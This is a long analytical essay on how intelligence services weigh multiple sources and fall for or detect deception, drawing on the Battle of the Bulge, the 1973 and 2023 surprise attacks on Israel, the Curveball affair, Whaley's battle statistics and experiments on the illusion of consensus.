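Some analysts never passed on their suspicions. Neil Webster, who analyzed German radio networks at Bletchley Park, recalled forty years later that his unit had seen a new network linking all the armored divisions, with orders to keep almost silent. The officers considered telling Hut 3, which edited decrypts for the commands, that this looked like preparation for an offensive, but decided against it because they would look silly if they were wrong. Peter Calvocoressi, a senior officer in Hut 3, later told Webster that the hut had its own suspicions but regarded drawing broad conclusions as the job of Eisenhower's headquarters. In his book, however, Calvocoressi cited the new network as valuable intelligence, as if Webster had reported it in time. siginthistorian uses the conflict between these accounts to warn against relying on either memories or records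 alone.

At the front, an American radio intelligence company located eight German divisions in the sector where the attack would come. Jay Von Werlhof, one of its analysts, recalled that the lieutenant in charge refused to send in the consolidated map because records from higher headquarters showed only four. Headquarters continued to believe there were four divisions partly because its own records had led the lieutenant to withhold the map.

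Cole found seven reports from December 13 to 15 that might have warned of the attack, including one from a woman who had seen woods near Bitburg full of German equipment. Four reached VIII Corps, which passed them to First Army. One reached Bradley's headquarters, whose briefers cited it on the morning of December 16, after the attack had begun, as confirmation that a German division was being relieved. Van Doren went through six books on the battle and found 24 such front-line reports, of which four got as far as First Army and one Bradley's headquarters.

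Reconnaissance pilots reported hospital trains, heavy rail traffic and flatcars loaded with Tiger tanks, and their reports reached the higher headquarters. Staffs assumed the trains were heading to the battles north and south of the Ardennes, and they gave flights over the Eifel low priority. Of the 71 missions that First Army's reconnaissance group flew from December 10 to 15, three were directly opposite VIII Corps.

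Senior officers later disagreed about who had warned whom. Colonel Dickson, First Army's intelligence chief, said he had predicted the attack. His December 10 estimate did forecast an all-out counterattack, but *The Winter Counteroffensives*, a chapter of Pogue's official history, points out that he expected it farther north and after the Allies had crossed the Roer River. Dickson was on leave in Paris on the day of the attack. Bradley wrote that nobody came to him with a warning about the Ardennes. Van Doren writes that General Strong, Eisenhower's intelligence chief, did so on December 14, and that Bradley replied, "Let them come!" Staffs kept few if any records of such briefings, so the disagreement may never be settled.

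The various Allied headquarters made different estimates of where the Sixth Panzer Army was, and each could accept or reject the others' analysis. EUCMH's *American vs. British Intelligence* (2025) argues that this arrangement spread responsibility so thinly that no one was directly accountable. No one was assigned to find out why the estimates differed.

### Two ways of using the same decrypts

Two American headquarters used Ultra in ways that come close to the test proposed at the start, in which one service keeps its sources apart and another blends them early. According to Van Doren, Colonel Oscar Koch, the intelligence chief of Patton's Third Army, barred the officer who tracked German units from seeing Ultra. That officer built a picture from all the other sources, and Koch then compared it with the decrypts. At 12th Army Group, the officer with the same job saw Ultra, interpreted everything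 else in light of it, and excluded reports that contradicted Ultra.

Koch did better, briefing Patton on December 9 on the German forces gathering in the Eifel. Patton went on preparing his own offensive. The US Army's *Third Army G2 Predicts Battle of the Bulge, 9 December 1944* recounts that he also ordered outline planning for a threat to the north. This helped him turn his army quickly against the German flank a week later. Three days after Koch's briefing, 12th Army Group announced that German defenses were becoming thinner and more brittle. Bradley's intelligence chief told Pogue that nobody had been reading his reports, so he had asked a well-known editorial writer to make them more exciting.

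The comparison is suggestive, but it is weak evidence. Van Doren's description of Koch's method comes from an officer who joined Third Army in March 1945, so Koch may have adopted the method after the battle. Koch also had a particular reason to study the Eifel, which lay beside Patton's planned advance. By December 13 his headquarters expected the Sixth Panzer Army to attack between Aachen and Düren, which was too far north. Strong, who had Ultra as well as every other source, had suggested by December 7 that the Germans might attack VIII Corps.

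Blending had advantages the rest of the time. A postwar Army study in the NSA's records calls Ultra "the guide and the censor" to conclusions from other intelligence. In Normandy, a captured pilot said that his unit was based near Essay. An air intelligence officer who knew only of an airfield at Lessay recommended bombing Lessay. Ultra showed that the Germans had plowed up that airfield and had fighters at Essay, and photographs then confirmed that Essay was the right field. At Brest, a count of prisoners soon proved that estimates from sources other than Ultra had put the German garrison 50% too low.

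Officers who handled Ultra therefore amended or vetoed passages in less secret summaries that conflicted with it. This removed many errors, but readers could no longer use the summaries to check Ultra. By the time the decrypts became sparse, the other sources had lost some of their independence. One of the officers warned in the same study against treating Ultra as a "neatly packaged replacement for tedious work with other evidence."

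The Sixth Army Group, farther south, kept the origins of its intelligence visible on one large map. According to DVIDS, the U.S. military's media service, the army group's Ultra briefer used red tabs for Ultra and blue for open sources. Only officers cleared for Ultra could look at the map, but they could see where the evidence for a German division's position came from decrypts alone. This method did not require separate offices.

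### Israel, October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on the afternoon of October 6, 1973. Egypt had disguised its preparations as part of a large annual exercise. It announced that it was sending some reservists home, and soldiers on the Suez Canal fished and lounged in view of Israeli observers. Israel could see most of the troops and bridging equipment, so the deception was about their purpose.

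Israeli military intelligence already believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. This view became known as "the conception." Much of the evidence for it was good Egyptian material, including documents from Ashraf Marwan, a presidential adviser who spied for the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. The conception was accurate until late 1972, when President Sadat gave up waiting for the weapons, but Israeli analysts kept using it.

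On October 1 and 3, Lieutenant Benjamin Siman-Tov, an intelligence officer at Southern Command, wrote that the exercise might be cover for war. His superior left the warning out of the command's reports. Other evidence reached senior levels, including a warning from King Hussein of Jordan and the sudden departure of Soviet families from Egypt and Syria. On October 5, military intelligence listed many signs of an attack but still rated war improbable. Marwan's warning that war would start the next day arrived that night, too late for Israel to mobilize its reserves.

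Israel also had secret listening devices on Egyptian communications, which may have been switched off. The historian Uri Bar-Joseph argues that Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, delayed activating them while his superiors believed they were working and found their silence reassuring. Zeira rejected this account and also maintained that Marwan was a double agent, which the Mossad denies. If Bar-Joseph is right, Israel's leaders made a worse version of the mistake over Ultra, because the devices could not have detected anything.

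The Agranat Commission, which investigated the failure, objected to military intelligence's near monopoly on national assessments. It recommended a research unit in the Mossad, a stronger one in the foreign ministry, and an intelligence adviser to the prime minister. These changes would give leaders a second opinion on the same reports. They would not necessarily have brought Siman-Tov's paper to leaders' attention, since it never left his own command.

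American analysts missed the war too, although they worked for different agencies in a different country. *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* (Heuer, 1981) cites a postmortem in which they described hastily comparing each day's reports with the previous day's. No single report was enough to change their minds, and they did not go back over the accumulated evidence. An analyst can miss a build-up this way even if every report arrives.

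Heuer argues from psychological research that deceptions which reinforce an existing belief seldom fail, because people explain away contrary information from channels the deceiver doesn't control. In his most extreme example, the British tried to discredit one of their own double agents so that the Germans would trust the others more, but the Germans kept believing in him however blatantly he behaved. This is a serious objection to relying on separate channels, since the contradictory information arrives but doesn't change the belief. But Heuer concedes that it is hard to prove a psychological cause for any particular historical mistake, and at al-Kibar analysts did change their assessment when the photographs arrived.

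### Curveball and his supporting sources

Before the 2003 Iraq war, American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq had biological weapons and truck-mounted factories for making them. *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of the WMD Commission's 2005 report, examines how they reached this and other wrong conclusions. Their main source on the mobile factories was an Iraqi engineer in Germany, code-named Curveball. German intelligence controlled access to him, so the CIA received his account indirectly. Curveball later told The Guardian that he had made the account up.

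To an outsider, the claim looked well corroborated. When Secretary of State Colin Powell presented it to the United Nations in February 2003, he described four human sources. The commission found that at least two of the other three gave no real support. One came from the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that wanted Saddam Hussein overthrown. The Defense Intelligence Agency had issued a notice in May 2002 calling him a fabricator, but the agency did not recall his report, and analysts started using it again within months. The second was an asylum seeker who, after the invasion, contradicted his earlier statement.

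These men need not have copied from each other. Exiles and asylum seekers who knew what Western services were looking for had similar reasons to supply it. That is enough to make several false stories agree, and an analyst who checked only whether the sources had met would have missed the shared incentive.

Some of the support came from outside Iraq. Leitenberg, an arms control scholar, points to a CIA official's December 2002 note that listed as confirmation that American contractors had built the design Curveball described and "it works." This showed that such a factory was possible, but it was hardly evidence that Curveball had seen one, because a competent engineer could describe a workable factory whether or not Iraq had built it.

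Satellite pictures of the site where he said he had worked contradicted him. They showed a wall across the route the trucks would have taken. According to the commission, analysts suggested that the Iraqis might have put up the wall to deceive satellites. This was plausible because Iraq had hidden weapons programs before, but it let the analysts explain away the contradiction, so their awareness of deception helped protect a false report.

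In findings excerpted by 911plus, the commission said the Defense Intelligence Agency's failure even to try to validate Curveball's reporting was a major one, and that analysts had discounted early signs of trouble. Doubts inside the CIA did not correct the assessments either. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* reports that one officer took her concerns to James Pavitt, the head of operations, who said that analysts should judge the source. Pavitt told the commission that he had known of problems with Curveball, but not that the biological weapons assessments depended mainly on that source. A provenance record attached to those assessments would have shown this dependence.

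Another officer recalled warning John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, that Curveball might be a fabricator. McLaughlin denied knowing this before Powell's speech and said he would never have allowed the material in if he had.

Whether political pressure contributed is still disputed. The commission had no authority to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence, according to a passage quoted in SourceWatch's *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States*. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) objected that this left open the basic question of whether policymakers should push the agencies harder, as the commission recommended, or whether White House pressure had caused the error.

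### Israel, October 2023

On October 7, 2023, Hamas broke through the fence around Gaza and killed about 1,200 people in Israel. More than a year earlier, Israel had obtained a version of the plan, which it called Jericho Wall. The New York Times reported that in July 2023 an analyst in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, warned that a Hamas exercise closely matched the plan. A colonel praised the work but called the scenario imaginary. Young women soldiers who watched the border cameras also reported unusual training near the fence, and many have since said that their superiors ignored them.

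The army's own inquiries, published in February 2025, found that intelligence officers had treated the plan as unrealistic because they believed Hamas was deterred and wanted quiet in Gaza. Hamas had encouraged this belief by staying out of two rounds of fighting between Israel and another armed group. The night before the attack, Israel detected that dozens of Hamas members had activated Israeli SIM cards. This had happened before without an attack, and commanders who discussed the signs that night thought an exercise was more likely.

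Israel's human sources were weak. The Shin Bet, the security service responsible for agents in Gaza, said in its March 2025 summary that limits on its freedom to operate there had made it harder to run them. A good agent, unlike a camera at the fence, could have reported whether Hamas meant to carry out the plan. Technical coverage also had gaps. The New York Times reported that Unit 8200 had stopped listening to Hamas's handheld radios in 2022 because it considered this a waste of effort.

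Technology alone does not explain the surprise. The plan itself was among the best intelligence a service can hope for, and the analyst who took it seriously worked in signals intelligence. More agents might have helped, but officers might have explained away those agents' reports too.

Israel also had several bodies that could give a second opinion, and since 1973 military intelligence had included a unit whose job was to argue against the prevailing view. Yet the army and the Shin Bet both assumed that Hamas was deterred. The Agranat reforms had added assessors but couldn't guarantee that those assessors would make different mistakes.

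In November 2025 a panel of retired officers under Sami Turgeman judged several of the army's inquiries inadequate, and the chief of staff ordered further work on how officers had handled Jericho Wall. The government and the security services still disagree about what Prime Minister Netanyahu knew. In 2023 officers wrote to him that Israel's enemies saw the country as weakened by internal conflict. Netanyahu denies receiving any warning of an attack from Gaza.

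### The opposite lesson from September 11

The 9/11 Commission, in its 2004 report, blamed American agencies for failing to share information. In January 2000 the CIA learned that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected al-Qaeda member, had a US visa, but it did not put him on a watchlist until August 2001, less than three weeks before he helped hijack an aircraft. FBI agents on related cases had not received the information they needed to look for him sooner, partly because rules separated intelligence from criminal investigations and were often applied too strictly. The commission wanted agencies to replace a culture of "need to know" with one of "need to share," and proposed a national center where analysts from different agencies would work on terrorism together.

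This seems to contradict Agranat, who wanted more separate assessors. Sorting the failures by what was missing removes much of the conflict:

| Contrary evidence | Where it stopped | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicions about a silent German network, 1944 | Webster's unit, by his account | Access |
| Radio fixes on eight German divisions, 1944 | A lieutenant who deferred to headquarters | Independent judgment, then access |
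| Air reports of trains and tanks, 1944 | Headquarters, which expected them to go elsewhere | Independent judgment |
| Siman-Tov's papers, 1973 | Southern Command | Access |
| Notice that a source was a fabricator, 2002 | Not linked to the report it concerned | Access |
| Match between Hamas's training and its plan, 2023 | Officers who thought the plan unrealistic | Independent judgment |

The 9/11 Commission focused mainly on who could see reports, and Agranat on who could interpret them. A service can follow both pieces of advice by circulating reports widely and having several teams assess them before seeing each other's conclusions. The WMD Commission recommended both better information sharing and more independent analysis. Sharing is also necessary for corroboration, because an analyst who is not allowed to know where two reports came from cannot tell whether they have a common source.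 siginthistorian similarly complains that thoughtless secrecy at Bletchley stopped analysts from understanding the work done one step before theirs.

Some conflict remains, as the lieutenant's map shows. He saw headquarters' estimate and, persuaded by it, suppressed better evidence of his own. A fusion program that displays its current estimate beside each new report could affect analysts in the same way. People who collect and first interpret evidence should therefore record what they have found before they see the combined picture. This takes time, which a service may not have the night before an attack.

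Wider access also puts sources at risk. The Allies restricted Ultra because one careless use could have led the Germans to change their ciphers. Wider access gives analysts more to read as well, and they already had more than they could manage before India's nuclear tests.

### What an inquiry can establish

An official inquiry can compel testimony and open secret files. The Agranat Commission learned of Siman-Tov's papers this way, and the WMD Commission could trace a discredited report from the fabrication notice into later assessments. No outside historian could have done either at the time. Inquiries are good at establishing who wrote what, when, and who received it, but they are less reliable on spoken warnings, where memories conflict and witnesses have reputations to protect. After the war Pogue interviewed the Allied intelligence chiefs, and two of the main rivals each claimed to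 have been right.

An inquiry also starts from a known disaster, which makes the relevant reports easy to pick out. Cole says he found his seven with hindsight. One American division had discounted the traffic noise in front of it because it had heard the same noise three weeks earlier, when a German unit was only leaving. Prisoners often repeated rumors of a great attack. In Israel, the chief of staff had raised the alert in the spring of 1973, at considerable expense, and no war followed. That made the next warning harder to act on, although the Egyptians may really have considered attacking that spring.

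Suppose that warnings like those in the Ardennes arrive before 80% of attacks but also in 20% of quiet weeks, and that an attack comes in one week out of 50. Such a warning raises the probability of an attack from 2% to about 7.5%. A commander could sensibly respond by sending out more patrols, and perhaps could also sensibly decline to cancel an offensive. An inquiry can help estimate the 80% figure from the files on attacks that happened, but estimating the 20% figure would require reading the files for quiet weeks, including those in which a headquarters rightly dismissed a contrary report.

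## Counts of historical deceptions and how often they worked

Counting the results of every case from a period should give a better estimate of how often deception works than studying wartime cases and inquiries picked for their outcomes. Barton Whaley, an American political scientist, made the first systematic attempt at such a count in the late 1960s, and later analysts have mostly reworked his files.

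### Whaley's battles

In *Stratagem*, Whaley (1969) studied 168 battles in 16 wars from 1914 to 1968. He tried to include every known case in which a war, campaign or major battle opened with strategic surprise, strategic deception or both, and found 68. He added 47 smaller actions that involved surprise or deception and, for comparison, 53 battles with specific evidence of neither. By 1979 he had expanded the collection to 232 battles, up to 1973, and the CIA's 1980 paper on deception maxims analyzed this larger set. Van Vleet (1985), an American army major, also reworked Whaley's files in the thesis *Tactical Military Deception*.

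| Set of cases | Surprise after a deception | Surprise without a deception |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic cases, 1914–1967 | 49 of 56 (88%) | 11 of 11 |
| Tactical examples | 25 of 28 (89%) | 19 of 19 |
| Contrast battles | none used deception | 0 of 53 |
| Enlarged strategic set, to 1973 | 76 of 76 (100%) | 11 of 17 (65%) |
| All 232 engagements, to 1973 | 123 of 131 (just under 94%) | about a third |

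Heuer's 1981 article gives the success rate of the 68 strategic cases as 91%. The difference from the 88% in the table probably comes from two entries for Germany's threat to invade Britain between 1940 and 1942. Whaley considered both deceptions successful, although there was no invasion and therefore no surprise. Counting them as successes gives 51 of 56, or 91%.

The US Army's *FM 90-2 Chapter 1*, part of a later manual on battlefield deception, lists some of the same German activity among its examples of failure. According to the manual, the German preparations were not believable because in 1941 they had only five landing barges and ten fishing boats for the supposed assault. Whaley, by contrast, thought the British readily believed in the invasion for more than a year after Hitler canceled it.

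The enlarged strategic set raises a similar doubt. According to Van Vleet, it consists of the original 68 cases and 25 new ones. The original cases included seven deceptions that brought no surprise, but the enlarged set has none, so someone must have reclassified all seven. The definition of surprise allowed this, because an attack counted as a surprise if the victim misjudged any one of its place, time, strength or style, or expected no attack at all. A deception about the place could therefore count as a success because the victim had underestimated the attacker's strength.

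These analyses all depend on Whaley's files, so they do not corroborate one another. Two were also linked through the CIA's Office of Research and Development, which prepared the 1980 paper and sponsored the study by Daniel and colleagues that Heuer worked on.

### How a battle got onto the list

The rate of surprise without deception depends heavily on how many contrast battles Whaley chose. In his 1969 lists, surprise occurred in 30 of the 83 battles without deception (36%). If he had chosen 106 contrast battles instead of 53, the rate would have been 22%. The figure of about a third for the larger set probably has the same weakness, so the gap between 94% and a third does not measure how much deception adds to an attacker's chances.

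Another problem with the success rate of deception is how Whaley found his cases. Only six were already labeled as deception when he came across them. About halfway through the research, he made it a rule to look closely for even faint hints of deception whenever a source reported surprise. A failed deception would seldom have prompted that search.

Suppose attackers try 100 deceptions and half of them bring surprise. If a researcher finds 90% of the successes but only 10% of the failures, the list will contain 45 successes and 5 failures, for a success rate of 90%. Whaley's list of strategic cases was probably less skewed than this, because standard histories of large operations usually mention surprise or deception. He thought that list was almost complete, but his tactical examples were only a selection.

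Some successes are missing too. Whaley finished shortly before the British and American governments began to open their files on deception in the Second World War. Because nearly all his cases involve an attack, his lists also leave out deceptions that no battle would reveal. In the 1970s, for instance, some American analysts suspected that the Soviet Union was misleading the United States about Soviet strategic missiles. If such a deception had succeeded, it might never have been discovered.

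The counts are therefore good evidence that deception has often accompanied surprise, even against capable opponents. Whaley was struck that the British, whom he considered the most masterful deceivers of the war, fell for cruder German deceptions. But the counts give little support to the idea that a deceiver today has a 90% chance of success.

### What the victim already believed

According to the CIA paper, 110 of the 131 deceptions fitted what the victim already believed, and 106 of those (96%) achieved surprise. Of the 21 that did not fit, 17 (81%) achieved surprise. This difference supports the rule that deceivers do better when they reinforce a belief than when they try to change one.

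The difference depends on very few cases, since each group had four failures. If a coder had judged two of the four failures in the smaller group differently, its rate would have risen to 90%. The coders also knew how each battle ended, and when a victim has fallen for a story, it is easy to conclude that the story suited the victim's beliefs.

Heuer attributes the rule to people's habit of explaining away contrary information. He adds that the same habit protects a victim when a deceiver has to change the victim's mind. Such a deceiver should begin with strong evidence that forces the victim to consider the false story, and quickly follow it with more. Saving the best evidence for last is risky because the victim may have ignored or forgotten the earlier hints. But if 17 of 21 deceptions that contradicted the victim's beliefs really succeeded, this protection is weak.

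Deception could benefit the attacker greatly. Whaley compared casualties after excluding the most extreme battles. Attackers inflicted an average of 6.3 casualties for each one they suffered when they achieved surprise with deception, 2.0 when they achieved surprise without deception, and 1.1 when they had neither. The ratio was 1.3 when deception failed to achieve surprise, but that average comes from only five battles. If a failed deception really harms the attacker so little, an opponent has good reason to try it.

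### More ruses, more surprise?

According to the second half of Jones's Lemma, controlling more of the victim's channels makes a deception more believable. Whaley came close to testing this by counting the broad types of channel each deceiver used to "sell" the story. In his introduction to the 2007 reprint, he called this count a crude but surprisingly effective measure of a deception's sophistication. That suggests that deceptions using more types of channel did better, as the lemma predicts.

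Such a pattern would only weakly support the lemma, because the count leaves out the channels the deceiver did not use. If a victim has only three channels and the deceiver uses all of them, the deceiver controls everything the victim learns. The same three ruses against a victim with ten channels leave seven that might contradict them, but the table would list both cases as three ruses. Commanders with more troops, time and secrecy can also stage more ruses, and those advantages make surprise easier regardless of the ruses. Only eight of the 131 deceptions failed, so dividing the cases by number of ruses leaves one or two failures in most groups.

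In November 1943 the British general Montgomery used what Van Vleet calls an elaborate and comprehensive deception plan for an attack across the Sangro River in Italy, but the deception failed. It threatened the whole front so that the Germans would hold back their reserves. But the terrain left Montgomery little choice except the obvious road, and the Germans had better roads behind their lines for moving troops to meet him. Rain also delayed the attack twice, giving the Germans time to reinforce. The false story offered no plausible alternative, so more ruses probably would not have helped.

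### Heuer's case against relying on more channels

Heuer used these statistics to argue against relying on more channels as the main defense. In the 68 strategic cases, no attacker kept perfect security and every victim received some more or less specific warning, but deception usually succeeded anyway. He thought this supported his view that leaks and uncontrolled channels are much less dangerous to a deceiver than planners fear. He concluded that an intelligence service should work mainly on its analysis and only secondarily on collecting more.

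To test this, one would compare victims who had many uncontrolled channels with victims who had few. Whaley's channel count covers only the deceiver's side. The nearest measure for the victim is whether it received a warning, which might mean one rumor or several good intercepts. Because every strategic case included a warning, this measure cannot explain why some of those deceptions failed.

The tactical battles vary more. In Van Vleet's tables, 44 defenders or attackers suffered surprise, and half had received a warning from their own intelligence. Another 57 avoided surprise, and 49 of those had received a warning. The odds of avoiding surprise were about six times as high with a warning. Unlike the percentages, this ratio doesn't depend on how many contrast battles Whaley chose, although it is reliable only if he chose typical ones.

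The true effect of warnings may be smaller, because historians are more likely to record a warning when commanders acted on it, and an intelligence staff that issues a warning has already taken the evidence seriously. Heuer is right that warnings often fail, since 22 victims were warned and still surprised. But the tactical battles don't support the stronger conclusion that contrary evidence makes little difference.

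The three tactical deceptions that surprised no one support the same conclusion. They include Montgomery's on the Sangro and a German attempt to disguise a counterattack against the Allied beachhead at Anzio, Italy, in early 1944. A traitor in Field Marshal Kesselring's headquarters revealed the truth about the counterattack through an agent in Rome who worked for the OSS, the American wartime intelligence service, and Van Vleet attributes the German deception's failure to this channel alone.

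The third failure was the American landing on Iwo Jima in 1945. The Japanese garrison had correctly estimated the date and knew which three Marine divisions were coming. Nobody has identified the source, though a security breach involving the Hawaiian press may have contributed. In two of the three failures, the victim had good information that the deceiver did not control. Three cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that a source the deceiver does not control can be decisive.

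Whaley suggested mapping the decoys that analysts recognize, because a map of false tanks and camps might reveal which objective the enemy wanted them to believe in. He found that analysts removed recognized decoys from their estimates of enemy strength, and he knew of no case in which they had mapped the decoys for their own sake. Mapping them would help with Heuer's problem, because analysts would study the contrary evidence instead of explaining it away.

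### When the truth looks like a trick

Suspicion of deception can lead an intelligence service to reject true reports. Whaley found ten cases in which detailed plans reached the intended victim before an attack. The victims believed all five sets of plans that were forged and rejected four of the five that were genuine. They were right in one case out of ten, while tossing a coin would have been right in five on average.

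The US Army manual describes an example of each error. Early in the Second World War, a German aircraft got lost and made a forced landing in Belgium. The officers on board tried to burn secret plans for attacking Belgium and the Netherlands, but the papers survived. According to the manual, the Belgian authorities took them for a deception because they could not believe the Germans would be so careless. In North Africa, the British printed a false map that showed difficult ground on the route around the Alam el Halfa ridge and left it in an armored car for the Germans to capture. The Germans believed the map and advanced straight toward the ridge, over rough ground.

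Both errors could follow from judging a document by how well it fits expectations. A forger makes a plan look plausible to the victim, while a real attacker seeking surprise often chooses something the victim considers unlikely. Ten cases are a small sample, but if this explanation is correct, checking whether a captured plan seems plausible can be worse than not checking at all. An independent channel could help in both situations. A patrol could have driven over some of the ground on the false map, and reports of German troops near the Belgian border could have supported the genuine plans.

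Heuer argues that just telling analysts to be more alert may make matters worse. If they become more skeptical of all their evidence, they have to rely more on what they already believed, and they will tend to dismiss whatever contradicts it, which may be the only true reports they have. Deception is also an attractive explanation for confusing events because it attributes them to a plan rather than to accidents and muddle, and because it can be made to fit almost any evidence.

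In November 1977, four years after Egypt's surprise attack on Israel, President Sadat announced he was willing to visit Jerusalem. Israeli military intelligence judged that the offer was most likely a deception to cover preparations for another attack. Sadat made the visit, and Egypt and Israel signed a peace treaty in 1979. Israeli analysts had good reason to be suspicious after the 1973 attack, but acting on that suspicion could have prevented the treaty.

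Some CIA officers believed that Moscow had sent Yuri Nosenko, a Soviet intelligence officer who defected in 1964, to mislead them. The agency confined him for more than three years before it accepted him as genuine. Heuer uses the case to show how hard it is to disprove a suspicion of deception. Wrong information makes a defector look like a plant, but accurate information doesn't clear him, because Moscow may have sacrificed it to build up his credibility.

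A source can also come under suspicion after giving a correct report. Whaley found that attackers postponed about 44% of the operations for which they had set a date. An agent who had correctly reported the original date then appeared to have raised a false alarm. False alarms preceded 20 of the battles he counted, and the victim was still surprised in 17 of those battles. In at least five of the 17, some of the earlier warnings had been accurate when sent. Richard Sorge, a Soviet spy in Tokyo, and Hans Oster, a German officer who warned the Dutch, both lost credibility this way shortly before their final, correct warnings. A service that scores its sources only by whether the attack came on the predicted day will therefore underrate some of its best ones.

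## Experiments on how people weigh several sources

Small-scale experiments can isolate how the origin of reports affects belief. Experimenters give two groups the same reports, change only where the reports come from, and measure how strongly each group believes them. Whaley's case counts could not do this, and nobody can rerun the German assessments of 1944 without Garbo to see what difference he made.

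### Four articles citing one expert

*The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) reports five online experiments, each with 240 American adults. In the first, participants read invented news articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving. One group read four optimistic articles and one pessimistic article, each citing a different expert. A second group read the same five articles, but the four optimistic ones all cited the same expert. A third group read only one article on each side. Everyone then rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they agreed that the economy would improve.

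The second group's average rating was 13 points higher than the third's, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations, even though both groups had heard from one expert on each side. If participants had counted experts, the two groups would have given the same ratings. The second group's average was only 2 points below that of the group that had heard from four optimistic experts.

| Experiment | Extra agreement with four separate sources | Extra agreement with one source cited four times |
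|---|---|---|
| News articles on Japan's economy | 15 points | 13 points |
| Student essays on a Swedish tax | 12 | 11 |
| News articles, with sources recalled before the rating | 14 | 11 |
| News articles, only participants who had called separate sources more believable | 20 | 14 |
| Reports of a bear at a school | 23 | 4 |

The participants had noticed the repetition. They did well when asked which experts the articles had cited, and even those who made no mistakes gave similar ratings to repeated and separate experts.

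In the first three experiments, the gap in ratings between separate and repeated sources averaged 2 points. Given the size of the groups, the true gap could be as large as about 5 points, so participants may have discounted repetition by up to 40%, but they fell well short of discounting it fully. In the fourth experiment, half the participants said beforehand that articles with separate sources would be more believable. Their ratings of the two kinds of article differed by 6 points, with a margin of error of about 9, which is too imprecise to show whether they acted on that belief.

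Trusting a repeated source can be reasonable, since four journalists may choose the same economist because that economist is unusually good. The second experiment used student essays to make this less plausible, but Yousif and colleagues accept that participants could still have thought the students had picked the most persuasive source. An intelligence analyst might similarly assume that if three agencies all repeat a defector's story, each has checked it.

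Desai, Xie and Hayes (2022), in *Getting to the Source of the Illusion of Consensus*, offered another explanation. Participants may doubt that four economists are independent, since all four could be using the same government statistics. When the experiments made clear that the experts had separate data, participants were more likely to trust four experts over one expert repeated. Part of the original effect may therefore come from participants giving separate sources too little credit. This also means that a provenance record is more useful if it goes back to the underlying data, not just to a named expert.

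People did much better in the bear case, where four articles quoting one witness obviously contained only one sighting. An agent's report of tanks in a wood is similar. A judgment about what an enemy government intends is more like the economic forecasts, and the Egyptian deception of 1973 was mainly about intentions.

### Averages that share a number

Economists study a related mistake called correlation neglect, treating reports that share information as if they were independent. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested it with students in Bonn, who earned more for accurate answers. The students estimated an unknown number from the estimates of four equally reliable computers. They saw the first computer's estimate directly. For each of the other three, an intermediary reported the average of that computer's estimate and the first computer's. The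 instructions explained all of this.

Suppose the first computer's estimate is 40 and the other three are each 100. The student sees 40, 70, 70 and 70. Their average is 62.5, which gives the first computer's estimate five-eighths of the weight. A student who works backward from each 70 to the original 100 gets the correct average, 85.

Many students averaged the messages they saw, while others corrected for the overlap almost perfectly. Most could do the arithmetic, and the main difficulty was recognizing what kind of problem it was. The students did much better when the experimenters simplified the problem or drew their attention to the original estimates.

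Asking about sources helped less in the experiments on news articles. When Yousif and colleagues had participants identify the experts before giving a rating, the average ratings hardly changed. A partial correction appeared only after the researchers removed the highest and lowest fifth of the ratings in each group, and it reappeared when they repeated the experiment. The Bonn students had a rule that described exactly how the messages overlapped, while the online readers had only names. A fusion display that lists sources may help less than one that separates the original observations from the reports that repeat them.

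### More information and more confidence

The CIA's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), a collection of articles Heuer wrote between 1978 and 1986, argues that extra information often makes analysts more confident without making them more accurate. The evidence for this came mainly from small studies of other professions.

Stuart Oskamp (1965) gave 32 psychologists and psychology students a real patient's life story in four installments. After each one, they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions. Their accuracy rose from 26% to 28% (guessing would have given 20%), while their confidence rose from 33% to 53%. Paul Slovic later asked eight experienced horse-race handicappers to predict races with 5, 10, 20 and then 40 pieces of information. They were no more accurate with 40 than with 5, but their confidence rose steadily.

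The general result has held up. *Effects of Amount of Information on Judgment Accuracy and Confidence* (Tsai, Klayman and Hastie, 2008) reports three further studies, including one on American football games. In each, confidence rose more than accuracy.

These studies support Heuer's warning about collecting more of the same kind of information, but they are weak evidence against adding an independent channel. Slovic's handicappers chose the information they considered most useful first, so the later items probably overlapped with it. An independent channel can sometimes reveal that other reports are false, but none of Oskamp's installments could have revealed that about the rest.

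Heuer also cites research on unreliable evidence, which found that people tend to decide whether to accept a report and then treat an accepted report as certain. Suppose an assessment depends on three independent reports, each 80% likely to be accurate. The chance that all three are accurate is only 51%, but an analyst who has accepted each one may have little doubt about the conclusion. Research also suggests that people have more confidence in a few consistent reports than in a larger collection with some contradictions. This makes it harder to benefit from a separate channel, because a good one may at first introduce contradictions.

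### Impressions that outlast their evidence

In a 1975 experiment by Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, students tried to tell real suicide notes from invented ones. The experimenters told some participants that they were doing well and others that they were doing badly, regardless of their answers. Even after the experimenters explained that this feedback was made up, both the participants and other students who had watched still tended to believe what it had suggested about the participants' ability.

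Heuer concluded that an intelligence officer who is told that an agent was under enemy control may keep the impressions that the agent's reports created. The officer may decide that the information was true anyway, or doubt the warning because the agent's story still seems convincing. Heuer wrote that he had repeated several of the experiments described in his article with small groups of analysts in class, but he did not publish the results.

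Later research supports a milder version of this. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that misinformation still had a small influence after it was corrected, with an average correlation of about 0.05. Corrections worked less well when the false information had come from a credible source, when people had heard it several times, or when the correction came late. All three conditions are common with double agents, so the average may understate the problem for an intelligence service.

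In the 1975 experiment, most of the effect on the students' views of themselves disappeared when the experimenters not only said that the scores were false but also explained how false impressions survive. A service could also give the remaining evidence to an analyst who had never read the discredited reports, which is a practical reason for separate judgment. This works only if the earlier assessments given to the new analyst do not repeat what the agent said.

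### Scoring rival explanations

Heuer's best-known remedy is the analysis of competing hypotheses, or ACH. The analyst makes a table with a column for each possible explanation and a row for each piece of evidence, then marks how consistent each piece is with each explanation. The analyst adds up only the inconsistent marks, and the explanation with the fewest is the most likely.

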